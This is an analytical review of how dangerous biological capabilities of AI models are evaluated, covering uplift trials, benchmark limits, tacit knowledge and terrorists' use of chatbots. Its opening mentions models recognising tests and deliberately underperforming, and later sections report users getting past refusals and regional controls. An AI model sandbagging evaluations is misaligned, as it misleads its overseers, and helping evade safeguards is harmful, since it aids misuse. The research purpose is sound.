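Some evidence also suggests that the problem is small for now. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning being in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. But it also notes that an outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (roughly, whether its goals match its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

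In a misuse evaluation, deliberate underperformance has the same effect as bad prompting. It lowers the share of models capable of helping with misuse that test positive, which makes a negative result weaker evidence. Recognizing a test can occasionally inflate a model's score too, because some models use that knowledge to find a shortcut to the answer.

### Small samples

Even a perfectly designed test can miss an ability by chance. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). This 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For larger samples, three divided by the number of attempts closely approximates the bound. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, for example, the bound is 0.57%.

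Such a bound is less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but someone who could run it 100 times would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Making 100 attempts is realistic for some cyberattacks, but much less so for laboratory work that takes weeks.

The attempts also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 questions per template and a modest correlation between them, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of questions. At that rate, the 520 prompts would count as about 150 independent ones. If an expert red-teamer tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, they count as one trial.

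Uplift trials have a similar problem. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial with 75 people in each group would detect a rise in success from 5% to 15% only about half the time. A negative result would therefore lower a 20% prior probability of such a rise only to about 12%.

Kaur defends negative results against people who dismiss them altogether, and claims that a test with no harmful outputs can even be stronger evidence than an observed failure of safety. The example compares a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts with one that does so on 0.5%. With 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one. But the worse model should produce about five harmful outputs and the better one two or three, so both of the results being compared are evidence that the tested model is the better one.

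The claim also concerns how often a model does something, whereas a capability evaluation usually tests whether it can do it at all. On that question, Kaur agrees with Barnett and Thiergart. If a test has a 5% chance of a false positive, one reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of about 20, while finding no successes hardly changes the odds when even a capable model would rarely succeed.

### How long a negative result lasts

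A negative result applies to one model with one set of tools. As the Naptime example shows, new tools can make it outdated even if the model stays the same. New models make it outdated faster. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year.

Suppose a negative trial cuts a developer's estimate of the chance that its model has a dangerous ability from 20% to 5%. If each new generation has a 10% chance of gaining the ability when the previous one lacked it, the estimate rises to about 15% for the next generation and 23% for the one after, which is higher than before the trial. A positive result stays informative for longer because later models will usually keep the ability.

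Developers rely on old negative results. Barrett and colleagues describe a rule in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay below the danger level. They object that DeepMind is meanwhile working to improve some of the same abilities to make its product more useful. They want the safety argument to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

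A rule like DeepMind's needs some warning before a dangerous ability appears. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart write that this requires milder "precursor" abilities to appear first, tests that detect them, and a gap before the dangerous ability that is long enough for someone to act. They think nobody can currently show that such a gap exists.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a simulation model of this kind of monitoring. They place models on a single scale of danger from 0 to 10, and their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss a danger but never invent one, so the estimate is always too low or exactly right. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have missed a model's crossing of the threshold is:

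Chance of a miss = e^(−k × d)

Here k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model is past the threshold. When k is 0.5, the tests miss 61% of models one unit past the threshold, but only 8% of those five units past. Negative results are therefore least reliable just after a model becomes dangerous.

Bova and colleagues then vary how the tests are spread across the scale. In the weaker of their two scenarios, with the threshold at 5, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10% if the tests cover the whole scale equally well, but 40% if sensitivity drops sharply above level 6. If the threshold itself lies beyond that drop, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%. The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't fall on a single scale. Still, the result suggests that a developer that tests only for mild abilities can collect many accurate results and fail to detect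 a more dangerous ability.

### When a pass means little

Real tests also produce false alarms, which Bova and colleagues leave out for simplicity. Righetti's 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* is about tests where false alarms are the main problem, and it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett and Thiergart. He argues that a model that fails the tests then in use is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A model can know obscure facts about viruses and still be unable to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. Even if it can, a novice may not know what to ask it.

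The two arguments are about different tests. In the worked example, failing the easy benchmark lowers belief to 3%, compared with 5% after a negative trial. Even many unhelpful models pass that benchmark, so a model that fails it is probably weak, provided the evaluators tested it properly. For the same reason, a pass is very weak evidence that a model is helpful. A pass counts for even less once a test is saturated. If 99% of helpful models and 97% of unhelpful ones pass, a pass raises a 20% belief to only 20.3%.

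Published benchmarks tend to pass more unhelpful models over time. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead decision-makers. For example, developers can run a public test as often as they like, and the answers can get into the system being tested. Both can raise scores without a matching gain in ability.

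Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly safeguards. Something like this may have happened with SecureBio's virology test. Forecasters' median risk estimate was no higher after o3 passed it. They may have come to see a pass as having a likelihood ratio close to 1, but the change of panel could also explain the result.

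Righetti proposes starting from a test hard enough that a pass would clearly justify expensive action, and agreeing on it in advance, because people can otherwise find a new objection each time a model passes. He imagines a randomised trial, much like the one in his later risk model, in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. He admits that agreement would be hard to reach. He doesn't know whether a 5% success rate should be enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%.

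A reader of the essay also pointed out that both groups might do well. The trial would then find no uplift, but the world would be more dangerous than people had thought. Safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce that danger.

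## Why did laboratory trials and benchmarks point different ways?

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly because of high scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored most expert virologists on the test. Yet novices who could use these models completed the core laboratory work no more often than novices who couldn't.

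Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the VCT targets tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Older biology benchmarks mostly test textbook facts or published procedures. VCT scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for a version of the model without its biological filters, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model did equally well on a revised test that makes shortcuts harder, so clever guessing probably doesn't explain the score.

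Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The VCT supports the claim that models are good at answering troubleshooting questions. But to benefit from this skill, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and carry out the advice.

### What happened in the laboratory

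In the summer of 2025, the trial's participants spent four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no procedures, and let them try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before they were randomly split into two groups. The AI group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that screen for dangerous biology. The other group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

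Five tasks, done with low-risk materials, together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
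| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed that result.

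The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was significant, at 80% against 63%. This result is suggestive at best, because it excludes people who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

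The AI group's advantage was more consistent in partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step except the final step of molecular cloning. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

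### What the result rules out

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and both rates turned out far lower. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

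The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. The 95% interval for the difference in core completion runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. In the trial Righetti imagined for his risk model, novices gained 10 points, which is outside that interval. Those novices had newer models and a longer, more complete task, so the actual trial doesn't refute his scenario. But it suggests that mid-2025 models had not produced a gain that large.

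The forecasters also expected more than the trial found. Parry and colleagues report median predictions of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most, predicting 30% and 40%. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups of forecasters may be noise.

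Differences between participants seem to have mattered at least as much as access to AI. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If the two had been unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to manage both, but at least five did, so successes were clustered in the same few people. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, and access to AI with about 1.8 times. A risk model that multiplies average success rates for separate steps without allowing for this clustering would therefore underestimate how many people complete all of them.

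### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The obvious explanation for the null result was that models can supply information but not manual skill, and the cloning task seemed to confirm it. Part of that task is desk work, in which participants work out which materials to combine and by what method. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if about four in five had failed in the lab work despite having a good plan.

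*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, checked the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. The other 29 started the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked.

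If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the laboratory work was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues say it "could be" that high, because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. The people who planned correctly were probably also better at laboratory work, so the true rate for everyone would probably be lower.

The conversations showed that the models often gave incorrect advice on a problem that required no hands-on work. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this in their transcripts, where models gave usable step-by-step help with cell culture but often got the details of cloning wrong. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were about equally likely to get them right.

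Bad advice can explain only part of the null result, though. The null result comes from comparing two groups, but the recoded figures cover only the AI group, and 18% of the internet group succeeded at cloning without any AI advice. Most likely, both groups found the planning hard and the models did not make it much easier.

Better planning advice might have raised the AI group's success rate at cloning. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The effect on the main outcome, completing the core work, is less certain because that also required virus production, a separate task at which only 14 people in the AI group succeeded. If 41% of those 14 had also managed the cloning, about six people would have completed the core work instead of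 four. If all 14 had managed it, 18% of the AI group would have completed the core work, nearly three times the internet group's rate. Flawed planning advice could therefore have hidden a large effect on the main outcome, but only if the people who were good at virus production were also very good at cloning.

### What novices did with the models

The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment may be the easiest way for a beginner to explain it. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

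Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas a novice may not know enough to do either. Transformer reports a similar pattern in Google's and Anthropic's own red-team exercises, where models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. A benchmark with questions written by experts would not measure most of these problems.

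On this account, the trial may have underestimated how much the models could help a more practised user. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, makes this point in a commentary for METR (2026). A trial's result depends on both the model and the participants' skill in using it, and that skill and the tools around the model may improve. But the trial could also have overestimated the effect, because its participants, unlike an attacker, started with a ready-made laboratory. Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

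### Trials that stop at the written plan

Most earlier trials involved no laboratory work. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how viable their plans were. The models dated from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

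Anthropic has since run its own trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists only Anthropic as having run one. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

In other trials, Anthropic asked people to write virology protocols. Those who used its models reportedly scored 1.82 times as high as the control group in one trial and 1.97 times as high in another. Both figures are just under 2, the level Anthropic treated as a warning sign.

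If a trial with small groups measures a ratio of 1.97, it can't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2. Suppose each group has ten people and the standard deviation of their scores is half the group's average. The 95% interval around 1.97 would then run from about 1.3 to 3.1. Because that whole interval is above 1, the trial would still suggest that the model helps.

The ratio also compares marks for a document. Doubling the marks may not double the chance of carrying out what the document describes, and the cloning task shows how many people can fail at that stage. Transformer reports that Anthropic, writing about Claude Opus 4.6, said it was "not sure" how uplift on an evaluation translates into the real world.

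These trials and the laboratory trial therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Writing a protocol is close to what a language model does by itself, so a participant can gain a lot by copying its answer. In the laboratory trial, the gains were clearest in getting started and reaching the intermediate steps, and least clear in finishing.

### Can words replace practice?

Behind the argument about the trial is an older one about tacit knowledge. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that analysts overrate the spread of information and technology and underrate the people and working conditions that make a technique succeed. (Vogel later sat on the advisory board for Hong and colleagues' trial.)

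Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies a similar argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A plant in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but took five years to produce it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the institute's scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of testing.

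She argues that tacit knowledge is more than tips nobody has written down yet. Some of it belongs to individuals who don't know they have it, and some belongs to a team, so no single person could hand it over and it disappears when the team breaks up. A novice also lacks the background to tell good AI advice from bad, and even perfect instructions would need adapting to local conditions.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rest on a mistaken belief that weapons work depends on skills that words can't convey. They cite attackers who taught themselves difficult technical work, and argue that models can already put the essential guidance into words.

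Jasper Götting of SecureBio gave Transformer an explanation of the VCT scores that fits this view. He suggested that people may call knowledge tacit because they can't hold many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold those facts, so it may be able to write down what an expert can't. Rodriguez and colleagues take a more moderate position, accepting that written protocols alone are unlikely to make a novice an expert. But they think repeated feedback from a model could make some novices "good enough" to be a threat.

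The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is concerned with whole weapons programmes, in which many specialists work together over years. The lone attacker Righetti models works on a much smaller scale, with fewer people to coordinate but also nobody to learn from. The Soviet case shows that instructions were not enough for a factory, but it is weaker evidence about what one person could do with an adviser that answers questions at every step.

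The laboratory trial's results partly support each side. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. About half of those in the AI group who attempted the planning part of cloning failed, although it needs no manual skill. These results are nearly the opposite of what a simple tacit-knowledge theory predicts.

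Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed in the lab, and fewer than one in five in either group succeeded at virus production. The popularity of YouTube also fits the claim that some skills are easier to show than to describe. But this is less reassuring about attackers, because anyone can already watch the videos.

Repeating the trial with better models could help decide between the two views. If the models got the planning right but novices still failed at the bench just as often, the case for a lasting practical barrier would be much stronger. If novices failed less often, that would suggest they can learn a good deal of the hands-on skill from written feedback.

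### How far the null result extends

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 conversations, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. The null result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models help novices. But the improvements don't show that current models would provide uplift, because the participants lacked more than correct advice.

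Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, so they may have blamed the participants' manual skills for failures that began with the models.

Keeping such evidence current would require regular trials. Righetti says this trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check conclusions drawn from the benchmarks, and considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

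Even a current trial of this kind would cover only novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst case, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers. In Righetti's risk model, most of the baseline risk comes from biology PhDs. They are better than novices at recognising wrong answers, so an AI model that failed to help novices might still help PhDs. Righetti wants trials with experts too, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

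## What do terrorism scholars say capability tests leave out?

Terrorism scholars mostly study people who, unlike participants in a laboratory trial, choose their own goals and can switch weapons or give up. They usually assess a particular group's or person's intent and capability together. An analyst taking this actor-centric approach first asks what a group wants and whose support it needs to keep, and then what a new AI model would add. A model that troubleshoots laboratory work may add nothing for insurgents who want to hold territory and already have enough rifles, but it could add a great deal for a small cult that has a biologist and wants the world to end.

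### Why most terrorists stick to familiar weapons

Some terrorism scholars use affordance theory, which grew out of the psychologist James Gibson's work, to analyse the choice of weapon. An affordance is something an object lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking would run out, could also time a bomb.

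In these terms, a benchmark measures a model's features. The model's affordances also depend on the user, including what they want and whether they can recognise good advice. A tool can also have a false affordance, a use it seems to offer but doesn't. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial encountered one when models gave them wrong advice about molecular cloning.

Two checklists describe the technologies that appeal to terrorists. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published theirs in 2007. Its nine items have initials that spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Audrey Kurth Cronin's list has ten items and overlaps heavily with theirs. According to Broekaert and Clarke's summary of Cronin's theory in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple, easy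 to carry and hide, and on sale to anyone.

A chatbot does well on both lists, while a biological weapon does badly because it is complicated, unreliable and dangerous to its maker. The lists therefore suggest that terrorists will use AI widely, but mainly for propaganda, target research and conventional attacks. However, nobody has properly tested either list, and nine or ten loosely defined qualities could explain almost any choice after it has been made.

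Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian reach a similar conclusion in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), but they start from how terrorist groups operate. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing one gives the security services more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian call terrorists "capable adopters" of technology that others have developed, and expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent.

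Terrorism scholars also doubt that most groups want an epidemic. Even the Islamic State would not want a disease to kill large numbers of its own constituents. Fishman (2026) writes in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that many groups calibrate their violence instead of maximising it. Such a group might prefer to use biology for economic disruption, which tests built around human epidemics could miss. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and overlook simpler, likelier attacks.

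Groups may avoid biological weapons for two kinds of reasons, and AI affects them differently. If a group avoids these weapons because they are complicated and unreliable, a model that made them simpler and more reliable would remove that reason. Most items on both checklists are of this kind, so the lists imply that terrorists' preferences would shift if a weapon became easy enough to make. But better technical advice gives a group no reason to change its mind if it is holding back because an epidemic would kill its own supporters.

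### Failed attempts as evidence

In past attempts, several organisations killed few people with unconventional weapons, even though they had far more money and people than any lone attacker and at least some wish to use such weapons.

| Organisation | Resources | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Tens of thousands of followers, including scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars | Nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 (it also sought biological weapons) | 13 deaths |
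| Al-Qaida | Large investment in research in the 1990s and early 2000s | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Some possibly workable chemical devices, but no serious operational capability |
| Al-Qaida in Iraq | A network of bomb-makers | Chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007 | People died in the blasts, but not from the chlorine, according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network |
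| Islamic State | About 30,000 fighters and taxes from a population larger than New York City's | Dozens of chlorine attacks, then mustard gas from 2015 to 2017 | Crude devices and weak mustard gas |

Smaller plots were no more successful. Jihadists worked on the poison ricin in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, but none of them used it in an attack. In 2016, a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. That is about ten times as many as were killed by the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI concluded were sent by a leading US government researcher on biological weapons.

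However, people who attempted attacks and failed did have the motivation. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that capability has constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has. He points out that Aum had plenty of money and motivation, and blames its repeated failures on a lack of tacit knowledge. An AI model may be able to explain why an experiment went wrong, which a manual can't do. Klempner works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His reading of Aum is still plausible, but it is less clear whether models can supply the missing skill, since the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial got little measurable help.

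A reassuring record may not stay reassuring, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten groups make a serious attempt over 30 years, each with a 1% chance of causing mass deaths. There is a 90% chance that all ten fail. If AI then raises each attempt's chance of success to 10% and ten more groups try, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, even though the number of people who want to do it hasn't changed. We can't tell from a clean record whether hardly anyone tries or several groups try and are bad at it.

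Other parts of the record are harder to explain by a lack of skill. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaida and other groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States. By May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although states and criminals carry them out. A well-funded group could presumably have hired someone with the skills. Terrorists may have found that bombs and vehicles served them better, which would support the actor-centric view.

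Evidence of intent can mislead too. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaida had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The CIA also learned that he had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist and told him that al-Qaida had material for a bomb. That boast was almost certainly false, but such reports added to US officials' fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The fear that Iraq would supply terrorists with these weapons became a major argument for the 2003 invasion, but Iraq turned out to have none. In this case, a careful assessment of capability would have lowered the estimate of the threat.

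### Whether intent responds to feasibility

Intent and capability can each affect both the number of attempts and their chance of success, because persistence is partly a matter of both. Klempner describes a rule under which about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. Righetti's estimates of how long attackers persist follow the same pattern.

By Righetti's estimates, if an attack takes a year of work, 8% of the people who start would persist long enough to finish. If AI shortened the work to three months, 32% would, a fourfold increase without anyone becoming more hostile. There are too few known biological plots to check whether the rule holds for them. The rule also gives a reason to make misuse inconvenient. Klempner expects that some attackers would give up if safeguards forced them to switch to a less convenient model and learn how to use it.

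A slow start says little about whether terrorists will adopt a technology later. In 2007 Fishman and his colleagues at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qaida was neglecting social media in favour of older web forums. Three years later it was adopting social media in earnest. (Fishman has since co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, so he too has a commercial interest, which he discloses.)

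Broekaert and Clarke describe terrorists' adoption of a technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, refinement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the authorities trying to stop it. They advise treating an early failure as part of learning. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs became more lethal through trial and error in the mid-2010s. Their quality fell towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. An AI adviser might have made the group less dependent on those engineers, but only as far as it could replace their practical experience. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely cases only moderately more severe.

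Terrorist movements also include people who could use technical advice. Of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. These technical graduates resemble the STEM graduates in Righetti's risk model. But engineering was the most popular subject, and an engineer who can build a bomb may have no advantage over other graduates in a virology laboratory. The people behind five successful plots also don't represent everyone who might attempt one.

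AI executives know a lot about what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how many people want to start an epidemic, and their companies have commercial reasons to emphasise how powerful the models are. Even so, some people who now worry about biological terrorism find the current warnings more credible than the ones before the Iraq war, because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians.

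### Rare individuals

Most of the evidence for restraint comes from organisations, and it may not apply to people who act alone. Byman and Subrahmanian see a bigger danger in cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death or the collapse of society rather than political change. The FBI calls some of them "nihilistic violent extremists". Many have no constituents to protect, so they have less reason to avoid a weapon that kills indiscriminately.

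An analyst could therefore be right about nearly every terrorist group and still miss the person who starts an epidemic. Righetti's baseline risk is calculated from fewer than three attempts a year worldwide, a rate too low for research on ordinary terrorism to confirm or rule out. Public records also probably leave out abandoned plots, and some of the plotters may have given up only because they got stuck.

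Reassuringly, the people with the least reason to hold back tend to have the fewest resources. An isolated person usually has less money and help than a group, and Byman and Subrahmanian note that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, problems AI can't eliminate. Aum was an exception because it had scientists and money as well as an apocalyptic ideology, but we can't reliably estimate from one case how often such groups will appear.

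### How Boko Haram used AI

Until recently, most public evidence about terrorists and AI concerned propaganda, because researchers can find it online. Broekaert and Clarke describe a magazine published by the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In June 2025, it ran an article calling the use of AI a religious duty for every Muslim. The publishers soon retracted that ruling but left the rest of the article up. A companion article suggested using a chatbot to think of ideas for a business selling modest clothing. Such enthusiasm is weak evidence of an organisation's ability to use AI in an attack.

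Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria for her report, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both main factions routinely used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in their work. Commanders used the chatbots to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong.

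Both factions had set up specialist AI units, which managed the accounts and passed advice to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and get round refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session.

A few trained people with laptops can put questions to a model on behalf of a whole armed group. This weakens one reason to doubt that such groups will use models widely, which is that internet access is scarce in some countries with serious terrorist threats. In Chad, for example, only 13% of people were online in 2025.

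Juelich's findings fit the prediction that terrorists will choose commercial tools and apply them to familiar weapons, but they contradict the common view that jihadists are slow to adopt AI and use it mainly for propaganda. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a former fighter who told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." His remark touches on reliability and the user's own safety, both of which are on Clarke and Newman's list, and it supports Klempner's claim that troubleshooting is what attackers most need from a model.

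The study offers clear evidence that the group wanted AI and invested in it, but much weaker evidence that it intended to pursue mass-casualty weapons. Some former members said they were open to such weapons, but the uses they described were all conventional. Someone who says in an interview that they are open to a weapon may not be willing to spend months trying to make one. Still, these statements are a reason not to assume that no established group would ever be interested.

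The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, or claim that any of them would have been impossible without it. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better coordination, but there was no comparison group, and other training could have contributed. The 27 former members may also differ from those who stayed.

Sources disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. Former members of one faction described training sessions from 2023 to 2025, so much of their experience was with models well behind today's. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users got past "some safeguards". The study did not test whether the same methods would still work. But Tech Against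 Terrorism (2026) reports that many of the models it tested gave meaningful help with bomb-making or attack planning in response to simple questions.

Other evidence suggests that Boko Haram is not alone in using AI. Small Wars Journal also reports that Broekaert and Webber found a significant increase in documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools in 2025. Byman and Subrahmanian cite an Indian charge sheet that reportedly alleges that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. Neither source shows whether the plots would have failed without AI.

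### Five biology cases with unclear motives

AI companies have evidence that outside researchers lack, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic concedes that evaluations provide evidence of a model's capability but can't demonstrate that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon.

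Three of the cases concern viruses and two concern venoms or other toxins. The users were working scientists, some with links to state or military institutions, and they had evaded controls meant to keep Claude out of certain regions. In the first case, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that described civilian researchers but planned the work at a military institute. The developer of the platform they were using then set up another company's model to handle questions that Claude refused. In another case, a researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and proteins vaguely in progress reports to a national programme.

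The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. These details give some evidence of what the models can do and of scientists' demand for AI, but they don't establish what the scientists wanted to do with the results.

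Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It says nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Openly stated malice usually suggests an unsophisticated user, because a more careful one would present the work as ordinary research. Even the user may not know the work's purpose, as when thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

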